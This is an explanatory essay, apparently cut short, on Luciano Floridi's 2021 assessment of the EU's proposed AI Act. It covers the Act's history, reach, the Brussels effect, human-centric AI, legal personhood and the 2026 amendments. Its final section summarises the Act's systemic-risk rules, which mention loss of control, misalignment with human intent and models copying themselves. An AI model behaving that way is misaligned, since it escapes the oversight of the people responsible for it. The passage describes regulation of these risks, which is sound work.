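# Luciano Floridi's 2021 analysis of the EU's proposed AI Act

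## The 2021 letter and the law it assessed

*The European Legislation on AI* (2021), by Luciano Floridi, is an eight-page editor letter in *Philosophy & Technology* about the European Union's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal on 21 April 2021. Floridi called it "a good starting point" for making AI in the EU ethically sound, legally acceptable, socially equitable and environmentally sustainable. He found its underlying philosophy "commendable, despite some limitations". He expected the final text to take time and effort, and thought the EU was ideally placed to write it.

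Floridi is an Italian and British philosopher known for the philosophy of information and digital ethics. In 2021 he was at the Oxford Internet Institute; he now directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. He had been a member of the Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, so he was judging a text that drew on guidelines he had helped to write.

Floridi, editor-in-chief of *Philosophy & Technology* since 2010, wrote the analysis as an editor letter, which is an opinion piece. The journal received and accepted the letter on the same day, 23 May 2021, about a month after the proposal came out, and published it on 3 June. This left no time for ordinary peer review, although Floridi thanked seven colleagues for comments on an earlier version. The letter contains no new data, and its claims rest on his reading of the proposal and his arguments.

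### From the ethics guidelines to the proposal

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group in 2018 with 52 members. The group revised a first draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in response to more than 500 submissions and published the final version on 8 April 2019. According to AIhub, the guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set out seven requirements, derived from fundamental rights, for those who develop or deploy AI systems. In its policy advice, the group also recommended new legislation and a risk-based approach, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater.

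On 16 July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming President of the Commission, pledged to propose AI legislation within 100 days of her election. Floridi said at the time that the strategy was reasonable but the timeline was unrealistic. He guessed it would take at least a year, and in the letter he admitted that even this had been optimistic. The Commission first issued a White Paper, a policy document for public comment, on 19 February 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was beginning to spread. The paper outlined a risk-based approach.

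The consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals and 352 from companies or business associations, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal. Most respondents favoured the risk-based approach, and many asked the Commission to define terms such as "high-risk" and "low-risk" clearly. Floridi would later fault the proposal on the same point. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the proposal's assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020, then approved a heavily revised version on 21 March 2021. The proposal appeared a month later, 21 months after von der Leyen's pledge.

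The Commission derived the proposal's requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had already tried out in a pilot. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), adopted by the European Parliament and Council, kept the connection. Under recital 7 in its preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Floridi openly stated his membership of the group, but in approving of the proposal's ethical basis and risk-based method, he was partly approving of his own group's advice. The same verdict from an outsider would count for more, though his involvement does not make his approval wrong.

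### Duties by level of risk

The Commission proposed a regulation, which binds people and companies in every member state directly, rather than a directive, which sets goals that each state must write into its own law. It had considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for each sector, and mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose one law for all sectors, with mandatory requirements only for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It judged that this would best serve its aims because the requirements would protect safety and fundamental rights where violations were most likely. Exempting other systems would also keep costs down. The Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500.

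The proposal would ban AI uses at the top of the risk scale, which the Commission considered contrary to EU values. One example is social scoring, in which a public authority uses AI to rate people's general trustworthiness based on their behaviour or personal characteristics.

High-risk systems, the next category, are legal only if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. The Commission's press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), gives the example of software that sorts CVs for an employer. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements.

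High-risk systems fall into two groups, and the difference matters for the dates on which the law takes effect:

- Stand-alone systems, such as the CV-sorting software, appear in a list in Annex III of the law. Most of their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves and then register the system in a public EU database. In the proposal, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) was the exception and needed an outside assessor.
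- Systems in products act as safety components of goods that already need an outside safety check, such as some machinery, toys and medical devices. For these the AI requirements become part of the existing check.

Some systems are subject only to a transparency duty. The operator of a simple customer-service chatbot, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A chatbot that serves a high-risk purpose can be subject to both this duty and the high-risk requirements.

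The proposal imposes no new obligations on all other AI systems, such as spam filters. Their providers may sign up to a voluntary code of conduct modelled on the high-risk requirements.

A system's risk level depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it, and much less on the technique it uses. The same text-classification method could carry no legal duties if it is meant to sort junk mail, but the full set if it is meant to sort job applications.

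### What Floridi judged and what he left out

Floridi did not summarise the proposal, because plenty of summaries already existed. He passed over "obvious shortcomings already identified by many", naming only the definition of AI and the list of banned uses, which he thought had loopholes. He suggested only conceptual improvements and left legal and technical questions aside. It would be unfair to fault him for these gaps, since others were already working on them. According to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, experts and interest groups generally supported the proposal but wanted a different definition of AI, a longer list of bans, and stronger enforcement and redress.

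Floridi also commented on the definition of a high-risk system and on one of the bans, the one on manipulating behaviour. In both cases, he objected to the concept behind the wording.

Floridi examined what he called "the philosophy behind the proposal", meaning what the drafters assumed about the reach of law, the place of human beings, the nature of AI and the meaning of risk. His standard of comparison throughout was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016. The table lists his main judgements.

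| Subject | Praise | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the law | It covers systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the maker is located, and other countries may follow its example | Risky research may move abroad and come back as imports with an unethical history |
| Fundamental rights | Human dignity and rights are the foundation, as in the GDPR | The approach seems more top-down and less flexible than the GDPR, with less focus on citizens' rights |
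| "Human-centric" AI | The vision behind the term is sound and includes the environment | The term is trivially true and dangerously ambiguous |
| Nature of AI | AI is a tool without legal personhood, and people remain responsible for it | None |
| Risk-based approach | Convincing, and in line with the view that ethics benefits the market | "High-risk" mixes two meanings, and the lower levels are unclear |
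| Ban on manipulation | The intention is good | The wording is vague and could catch harmless systems |
| Data quality | The required properties are highly desirable | Real data sets rarely have them in full, so minimum thresholds would be better |
| Redress for harm | None | Consumers need more protection and better remedies |
| EU digital law as a whole | Together with other digital laws, the Act would form a kind of constitution for digital life | None |

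### From the proposal to the amended Act

Floridi thought the proposal might need "a couple of years" to become binding law. He recalled that the GDPR had taken four years to negotiate and did not apply until two years later. The AI Act went through negotiations faster than the GDPR but is taking longer to apply.

The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, had to agree on the text. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the dates. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament did so on 14 June 2023. Their negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the compromise on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and both signed the Act on 13 June 2024, a little over three years after the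 Commission had proposed it. During those years they added rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie today's chatbots. The 2021 proposal had not covered these models, so Floridi had no occasion to discuss them.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the bans applying from 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and the transparency duties from 2 August 2026. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in products a year later.

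The legislators changed that date before it arrived. The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Parliament adopted its text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

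The Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. These systems are used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The last main group of duties will therefore begin to apply more than seven years after the proposal, compared with the six years Floridi counted for the GDPR.

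In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explained that they delayed the date because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. They thought keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. They also clarified the scope of the 2024 Act's grace period for systems in circulation. If a provider has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

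The amendment changed the Act's substance as well as its dates. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI functions that only assist the user or improve performance. It moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into the separate EU law on machinery. It also tightened the Act in one place, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

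A comparison of Floridi's judgements with the adopted law therefore has to use the 2024 Act as amended in 2026. Its rules on banned practices and transparency already apply. Several of his sharpest criticisms concern high-risk systems, but no provider will have to meet the requirements for those systems before December 2027, so for now a comparison can cover only the wording of those requirements.

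## The reach of EU law beyond EU territory

The AI Act's rules on whom it binds have applied since February 2025, so readers can compare Floridi's account of the law's reach with provisions in force.

### Aterritoriality and the loan program

States traditionally make law for their own territory, an arrangement often called Westphalian after the peace treaties of 1648. Floridi placed the proposal in a "post-Westphalian world", where law and territory are no longer automatically linked. He called the proposal aterritorial, arguing that what counts is whether an AI system has an impact on European citizens, regardless of where the company that provides or uses it is located. His example was a loan management program based on machine learning.

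The more usual word is "extraterritorial", but Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law whom Floridi cites, uses it narrowly in *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014). For her, a law is extraterritorial only if it binds people who have no relevant connection with the lawmaker's territory. Territorial extension requires a connection, such as a sale in the EU, but lets the authorities take account of what the seller did abroad. An importer of meat, for example, may have to show how a foreign slaughterhouse treated the animals. Floridi accepted that the proposal was a case of territorial extension, but he preferred his own word because it fitted better with his other ideas about the EU's digital power.

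Article 2 of the adopted Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers three main groups:

- providers anywhere in the world who place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there
- deployers (organisations that use an AI system) that are established or located in the EU
- providers and deployers in other countries, if the system's output is used in the EU.

If a bank in Milan buys a loan program from a Californian company, that company has placed a system on the EU market and must comply with the AI Act. If the bank instead sends applicants' data to a contractor in India, which runs the program there and returns only the scores, the contractor must comply too. The European Parliament and Council described an arrangement of this kind in recital 22 and said they wanted to prevent circumvention. The wording in the recital is "intended to be used in the Union",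 while the binding article has only "is used". A foreign company that never meant its output to reach the EU could therefore dispute whether the Act covers it.

Floridi's test and the Act give different answers in some cases. The Act does not protect an Italian in New York who applies to a New York bank, although she is a European citizen. It does protect a Brazilian living in Milan, because recital 22 refers to people located in the Union, whatever their citizenship. Floridi probably used "citizens" loosely. A harder case is a Milan bank that uses the program only on applicants in Tunis. Under Article 2 the bank is still a deployer established in the EU, so the Act applies even if nobody in the EU is affected. It applies because of the user's location, which Floridi said would not count. The proposal already had the same three triggers.

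Scott's term therefore describes the law better than Floridi's does. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, also call the Act's reach a territorial extension. Territory also matters when an authority tries to collect a fine. According to AI World's summary, Czerniawski (2024) found that enforcing the GDPR outside the member states had been persistently difficult and expected similar trouble with the AI Act.

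### The argument for a Brussels effect

Companies may follow EU rules even where the law does not reach. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named this the Brussels effect, and Floridi expected the AI Act to extend it. His argument has four steps:

1. The EU has 450 million people and about a sixth of the world economy, so AI companies are unlikely to ignore it.
2. Companies that sell there face steep fines, so they will comply.
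3. A single approach worldwide is more practical than several.
4. Companies will therefore end up following EU rules in other countries as well.

The size of the EU market and the fines give companies a reason to comply inside the EU, but not elsewhere. Whether they also comply in the rest of the world depends on the cost of running two versions. Floridi also cited reputation, since a company would find it hard to explain why it applied lower standards elsewhere. Bradford's own list of conditions is longer. According to Gstrein's summary in *European AI Regulation* (2022), the regulator needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and strict standards. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and products that are costly to split into separate versions.

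Floridi cited fines ranging from €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover to €30 million or 6%, whichever is higher. The table compares the proposal's maximum fines, as Gstrein sets them out, with those in Article 99 of the adopted Act.

| Breach | Proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Data rules for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
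| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| False or incomplete information to authorities or assessors | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

The legislators raised the top fine and lowered the rest. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum for breaking the data rules fell from €600 million to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures rather than the higher. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended that relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the category, though not for breaches of the bans. The lower fines barely weaken the argument, because 3% of a large company's turnover is still far more than the Commission's estimate of the cost of compliance.

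The claim that one version is more practical than two is weaker. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the proposal use by use and expected companies to apply only parts of it worldwide. Much depends on how early in development the EU version must differ from the version for other markets. If they split early, the company must maintain two products almost from the ground up, and selling the EU version everywhere may be cheaper. A second version costs very little when the difference comes late, as with a notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot.

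Siegmann and Anderljung reached opposite conclusions about the two products Floridi used as examples. They thought a Brussels effect likely for medical devices, because manufacturers tend to sell one product worldwide and changing it could require them to repeat expensive safety studies. They thought it unlikely for credit scoring, which is mostly done by national or regional companies under differing local rules. Floridi's loan program is therefore a good example of the law's legal reach but a poor example of its market influence.

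Software is generally easier to vary by country than manufactured goods. According to Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, a company can write different code for different countries much more easily than it can build two conveyor belts in a factory. The exceptions are systems built into an international platform or network.

Almada and Radu also expect a limited Brussels effect, but they object to the regulatory model that would spread. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so the drafters based the Act largely on the EU's power over the single market and modelled it on product-safety law. That model suits hazards whose likelihood and severity can be estimated, but it suits rights less well because some harms to them are hard to measure and others build up from many small acts. Companies and governments that copied the Act would copy this weakness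 too. If Almada and Radu are right, a successful Brussels effect could undermine the "leadership by example" that Floridi hoped for.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that there will be a single rule-setter. He argues that AI is too uncertain for any regulator to know yet which rules work, and that the Act leaves much open. He expects governments to watch each other's experiments and borrow selectively, with the EU learning from others as well as teaching them.

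One reply to these doubts concerns general-purpose models. Almada and Radu point out that most companies build on models from a few large suppliers, and that even a large supplier may find a separate EU version too expensive. EU rules could then affect other countries through these models. This seems to be the best remaining route for a Brussels effect, but it is a prediction, as are most of the arguments on the other side. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so nobody can observe how companies treat them worldwide.

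### What other countries did

Floridi wrote that the EU would extend its laws through markets rather than legal means. Yet he expected a "harmonising" effect on countries such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UK, which amounts to influence on their laws.

South Korea came closest to the EU model. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk systems, but it caps fines at 30 million won, less than €20,000. Canada's government proposed a law on high-impact systems in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. The UK government decided in 2023 to rely on existing regulators instead of a general AI law. Of the four, only South Korea is a fairly clear example of EU influence, and the resemblance does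 not prove that it copied the EU.

Floridi expected the Act to have less influence in China and the US. He thought China might take inspiration from it while developing its own approach. China had already begun to do so by March 2022, when, as Gstrein notes, it had put the algorithms that recommend content and products under government control. The EU adopted its Act more than two years later. Crum writes that the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek seems to have reduced China's interest in regulatory cooperation.

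Floridi predicted that the US federal government would act through antitrust law and that the EU would influence state laws. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems partly supports the prediction about the states, though Colorado postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. At the federal level, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023 and President Trump later cancelled it, but neither step had much to do with antitrust.

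Floridi also thought that a future EU-US Trade and Technology Council might become a shared platform. The council was set up in 2021 and held its sixth meeting in April 2024, but relations then worsened. Santosuosso (2025) writes in *The AI Act, its travel companion, and a constitutional question (of survival)* that the removal of EU digital rules was a crucial issue in the tariff talks of August 2025.

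The Act's form may partly explain why it has few imitators. In CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls the Act a "patchwork" of product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes. Even EU lawyers struggle with it, so a foreign ministry would have difficulty using it as a model.

### Digital constitutionalism and the "legislative square"

Floridi saw the AI Act as one side of a "legislative square". The other sides are the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, which sets platforms' duties over illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their power against competitors. He added that the Data Governance Act, on data sharing, would make the square a pentagon, and the European Health Data Space would make it a hexagram. All six are now in force.

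Floridi thought these laws would together amount to digital constitutionalism. Like a state's constitution, they would guarantee rights and limit the powerful, including private companies, but in digital life. He linked this to digital sovereignty, the power to decide the rules for technology and data within one's own jurisdiction. The Italian jurist Franco Pizzetti, whose argument Santosuosso reports, reaches a similar view but bases it on territory, which Floridi wanted to leave behind. Pizzetti sees EU rules as an expression of European sovereignty because service providers must obey them whenever the user is in the EU, whatever their contract says.

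Santosuosso objects that a constitution also organises the powers that make, apply and judge the law. He sees no political or institutional body capable of defending the EU's digital rules against outside pressure, and compares the rules to a bill of rights without the powers to enforce it. He also doubts that a text of 113 articles and 180 recitals could serve as a bill of rights.

The 2026 amendment addresses part of this. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to inspect and fine. But the amendment also exposes a different weakness, because constitutions are normally hard to change and the legislators rewrote parts of the AI Act by ordinary procedure less than two years after it entered into force. A defender could reply that the rights are in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights,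 which has the same rank as the treaties. In that case the Charter is the constitution, and the legislative square only applies it.

Floridi wrote that in setting rules for digital life, the EU "is not simply ahead; it has no competition". The simplification drive of 2025 and 2026 puts that in doubt. The Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by 25% for companies and 35% for small and medium-sized companies by 2030, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). Besides the changes to the AI Act, the Commission proposed a wider Digital Omnibus that would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and merge the Data Governance Act into another law. That would alter one side of the square and remove the fifth side of the pentagon. Negotiations on this wider proposal had not begun by the end of March 2026.

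His claim is still plausible if it means that nobody else has legislated so comprehensively, but not if it means that the EU sets its rules free of outside pressure. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said in August 2025 that the EU had long believed its 450 million consumers would bring it geopolitical power, and that this "illusion" had evaporated that year. Bradford is more optimistic, and Santosuosso quotes her as calling the American withdrawal from AI governance an opportunity for Europe to lead. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that loosening the rules could strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate the market, and so weaken the sovereignty the EU wants.

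### Atemporality and the imported medical device

Floridi also saw a risk that strict rules would only push dubious research out of the EU. A company could do the unethical part of its work abroad, and the EU could then import the product after checking only whether it currently complied. His example was an AI-based medical device trained on personal data without complying with the GDPR or the AI Act. In response, he proposed a principle he called atemporality, under which it should not matter when the unethical steps were taken. He thought that ignoring this principle would contradict the law's aterritoriality.

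The contradiction is less clear than Floridi suggests. His test for aterritoriality is impact on European citizens, and a device that diagnoses Europeans safely may do them no harm, however its maker treated patients elsewhere. A law could consistently apply to a device's present effects but not to its history. Atemporality needs the further premise that the EU should not benefit from conduct abroad that it forbids at home. Floridi comes close to supplying such a premise when he cites the EU's treaty commitment to uphold its values in its relations with the wider world.

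Floridi noted that the proposal already moved toward applying EU law beyond EU territory. A hypothetical case that tests the adopted Act's reach is a company outside the EU that trains a diagnostic device on hospital records it had no permission to use.

While the company is developing the device, the Act imposes almost no obligations. In recital 25, the European Parliament and Council excluded systems built solely for scientific research, as well as product development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exclusion also applies inside the EU, so the Act gives companies little reason to move their research abroad, though the GDPR gives them more. The boundary of the exclusion is uncertain in places. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to systems that a company uses only internally.

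Once the company sells the device in the EU as a high-risk system, Article 10 and recital 67 require the provider's data practices to cover where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. An assessor could therefore find out about the hospital records. But the Act has no general rule that keeps a device off the market because its training data was wrongfully obtained. The GDPR may not help either, since it does not normally cover a foreign company's use of foreign patients' records. If the records came from a hospital in the EU, though, that hospital had to comply with the GDPR when it handed them over.

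The 2026 amendment could weaken the check on data. Medical devices are still subject to the Act's full requirements. But the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it may limit those requirements, including the data rules, because other product law protects people equally well.

Timing matters most for devices already on sale. The grace period for existing systems covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before August 2028 may keep selling new units of the same design without meeting the requirements. Legislators often spare existing products, with good reason, because companies cannot redesign everything at once. The grace period is still the opposite of atemporality, because two identical devices with the same history can face different rules depending on when the first unit was sold.

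The Act comes closest to Floridi's principle in its copyright rules. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content. Recital 106 adds that the copyright duty should apply wherever the training took place. On this reading, a company that sells a model in the EU could not avoid the duty by copying protected works in a country with looser rules. However, the statement about place appears only in the recital, and copyright law is traditionally territorial, so courts may read the duty more narrowly.

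The fullest treatment of this issue for personal data is in Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. The opinion covers models that developers trained unlawfully on personal data. If such a model still contains personal data and another company deploys it, that company should make an appropriate check on whether the training was lawful. Authorities can order corrective measures, up to deletion of the model. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use and the earlier breach should not affect it. A hospital could then lawfully use a diagnostic model that had been trained unlawfully, which Floridi wanted to prevent.

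## Human-centric AI and AI as a tool

The Commission summed up the purpose of its proposal as "human-centric". Floridi called the term anachronistic and "both trivially true and dangerously ambiguous". He was much happier with the proposal's description of AI as a tool, with people responsible for what it does.

### The case against "human-centric"

Floridi thought it trivially true that AI should be "human-centric", because any technology must serve humanity. He also thought the term ambiguous, because it seems to be a synonym of "anthropocentric", which suggests that everything in nature exists for people's use. He wrote that the planet had already suffered a great deal from humanity's obsession with its own importance.

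"Human-centric" can mean at least three things:

- People come before machines, so AI should serve human ends and stay under human control.
- People come before profit, so nobody should sacrifice their rights to make AI cheaper or more lucrative.
- People come before nature, so the environment matters only as far as it is useful to them.

The EU's texts most clearly support putting people before machines. In recital 6 of the adopted Act, the European Parliament and Council describe AI as "a tool for people", with human well-being as its ultimate aim. The texts give weaker support to putting people before profit. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but the first purpose listed is a better-functioning internal market, and another is to promote the uptake of AI. Companies may pursue profit within the limits the Act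 sets.

Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the definition of the human-centric approach from the glossary of the 2019 ethics guidelines. Under this definition, human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status", but the approach also entails consideration of the natural environment, other living beings and future generations. Floridi's own expert group had therefore ruled out the meaning he feared two years before he wrote his letter. Krištofík objects that the definition refers to living beings "that are part of the human ecosystem", which makes their importance depend on people. The texts require care for nature, but not clearly for its own sake.

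"Trivially true" is also too harsh. It may be obvious that technology should serve people, but not all technology does. A social scoring system can serve the authority that runs it at the expense of the people it scores. Legislators often write down obvious principles because people break them. The complaint is fairer if it means that the term "human-centric" settles few disputes. Police who film a demonstration and the demonstrators who object could both claim to want human-centric AI.

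Floridi partly answered his own criticism of the word "human-centric". He found the vision behind it sound because the proposal valued AI as a "green" technology that could help against pollution and climate change. He linked this to the Green and the Blue, his project for joining environmental and digital policy. But praise for AI's environmental uses does not address its environmental harms, such as the large amount of electricity that even a flood-forecasting model may need.

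### Environmental duties in the adopted Act

The legislators kept "human-centric" in recitals 1, 6 and 8 and in Article 1. They also added environmental protection to the Act's aims, one of the last additions to the text according to Krištofík. Article 1 lists it with democracy and the rule of law among the things the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

The duties that follow from this aim are modest:

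- Under Article 40, the Commission must ask the European standards bodies for documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently.
- Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must record the model's known or estimated energy consumption and show it to the authorities on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.
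- Under Article 3, serious harm to the environment counts as a "serious incident". Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models have to report such incidents.
- Under Article 95, the voluntary codes of conduct can cover environmental sustainability and energy-efficient design.

None of these provisions limits how much energy a model may use. A company could train a model that uses an extreme amount of energy, record the consumption accurately and comply in full, without having to publish the figure. Annex XIII also lists energy use among the criteria for identifying the most capable models, but only as an indicator of how much computing went into training. Stronger rules may follow, since the European Parliament and Council want the Commission to report by August 2028 on progress with the energy standards and on whether further measures are needed.

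The 2026 amendment also keeps the term. In its first recital, the European Parliament and Council summarise the Act as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and leave out the environment. The omission has no legal effect on Article 1, but it fits the low priority the environment has in the Act's duties. These weak environmental duties are a bigger problem than the term Floridi criticised.

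### Human-centredness as privilege or responsibility

In *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) returned to the term and softened his verdict. He now found purely human-centric rhetoric old-fashioned, "Not because it is wrong, but because it is not right enough". He argued that AI should serve all of humanity and the whole environment, and that people should set it objectives that are socially preferable and at least ecologically sustainable.

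Krištofík goes further, using Floridi's own philosophy. In Floridi's information ethics, people, animals, ecosystems and machines all belong to one shared environment, the "infosphere", and everything in it has some inherent value because it carries information. Krištofík combines this with Rosi Braidotti's posthumanist philosophy, which questions treating humans as separate from everything else and superior to it. He concludes that better drafting could not repair the Act. In his view, the legislators started from a rational, independent, property-owning individual and set that figure against the machine. He thinks this neglects nature and the many people who do not resemble that figure.

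Krištofík would therefore treat the human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems as a continuing task shared among developers, users and the people affected, instead of a single person's approval of each output. He would also make environmental assessment part of the law from the start.

His criticism is strongest on the environment, where the late addition and weak duties support him. His philosophy is less helpful when interests conflict. If a river and a data centre both have inherent value, legislators still need a reason to protect one from the other. His ideas for oversight rely on transparency and monitoring, which the Act already requires in some form and people can support without accepting his view of reality. He also suggests less rigid oversight could foster innovation, but offers no evidence.

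Battaglia, a philosopher at the University of Salento, gives a better defence of the EU's wording in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026). She separates human-centredness from human superiority. She argues that people belong at the centre because they can control their actions and answer for them, which gives them a burden of care towards other beings. She reads Floridi as also turning human centrality into a moral burden. She argues that posthumanism does not explain well who should do what, because it lacks an account of action.

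Battaglia does not think the EU's own version succeeds. It rests on human rights, and she finds no argument in it for extending concern beyond people to animals, ecosystems or future generations. The EU merely lists them next to human interests. Article 1 fits her description, since it puts environmental protection at the end of a list of Charter values. "Human-centric" therefore reasonably describes who must act, since only people and their organisations can obey a law, but it is a poor guide to whose interests count.

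### The argument against legal personhood

The idea that people must answer for AI is also why Floridi praises the Commission for not proposing to make robots "electronic persons". In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked it to consider this status for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution opened with references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018, arguing that Parliament had overrated what robots could do and drawn too much on science fiction.

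The High-Level Expert Group had a similar dispute. Its first draft of the ethics guidelines, from December 2018, mentioned "artificial consciousness" and AI with "subjective experience". Floridi was among the members who insisted on removing such passages, which he considered unscientific. By October 2020 Parliament had turned against legal personality for AI, so the Commission had little reason to revive the idea in 2021.

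Floridi's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a technology for solving problems and performing tasks.
2. Responsibility for an AI system rests entirely with the people who design, manufacture, market and use it.
3. An AI system should therefore have no legal rights or duties, such as owning property, signing contracts or being a party to a lawsuit.

The first premise does not establish the conclusion. A company has no mind either, yet it can own property, sign contracts and sue. Legislators made companies legal persons because this was useful, and they could in principle do the same for software. The experts anticipated this comparison in their letter, arguing that a company has human beings who represent and direct it, whereas an autonomous robot would not.

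Their reply can be taken further. If people direct a robot, the law can hold those people responsible, and personhood adds nothing. If nobody directs it, personhood lets an injured person sue the robot, but the robot has no money unless somebody provides it. A supporter of personhood could propose that manufacturers pay into a fund for each robot, but compulsory insurance would achieve the same result without creating a new kind of legal person or helping manufacturers avoid liability.

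Floridi's conclusion is therefore sound, but it depends on the second premise, which is a decision about where the law should place responsibility. That decision could stand even if AI became far more independent than an ordinary tool. It would not settle what people would owe an AI system that could suffer, but Floridi regards that possibility as fanciful. Even Krištofík, who rejects much of the EU's approach, thinks the expert group was right to set consciousness and legal personhood aside.

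Floridi wrote that the proposal "excludes the possibility" of legal personhood for AI. That is slightly too strong, because neither the proposal nor the adopted Act contains a rule on the subject. The legislators instead placed every duty on people and organisations, such as providers and deployers.

### General-purpose models and loss of control

Floridi treated the refusal of personhood and the absence of "sci-fi speculations" as parts of the same achievement. The adopted Act separates the two. It grants AI no legal status, but it includes rules for the danger of a machine getting out of control, which can happen even if the machine has no mind or legal rights.

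The rules concern general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council define this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate models below this threshold, using criteria such as their autonomy, the tools they can use and their number of users.

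A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents and possible remedies
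- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Recital 110 lists the dangers the legislators had in mind, some of which would have sounded like science fiction in 2021. They include weapons development, cyberattacks, disinformation, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

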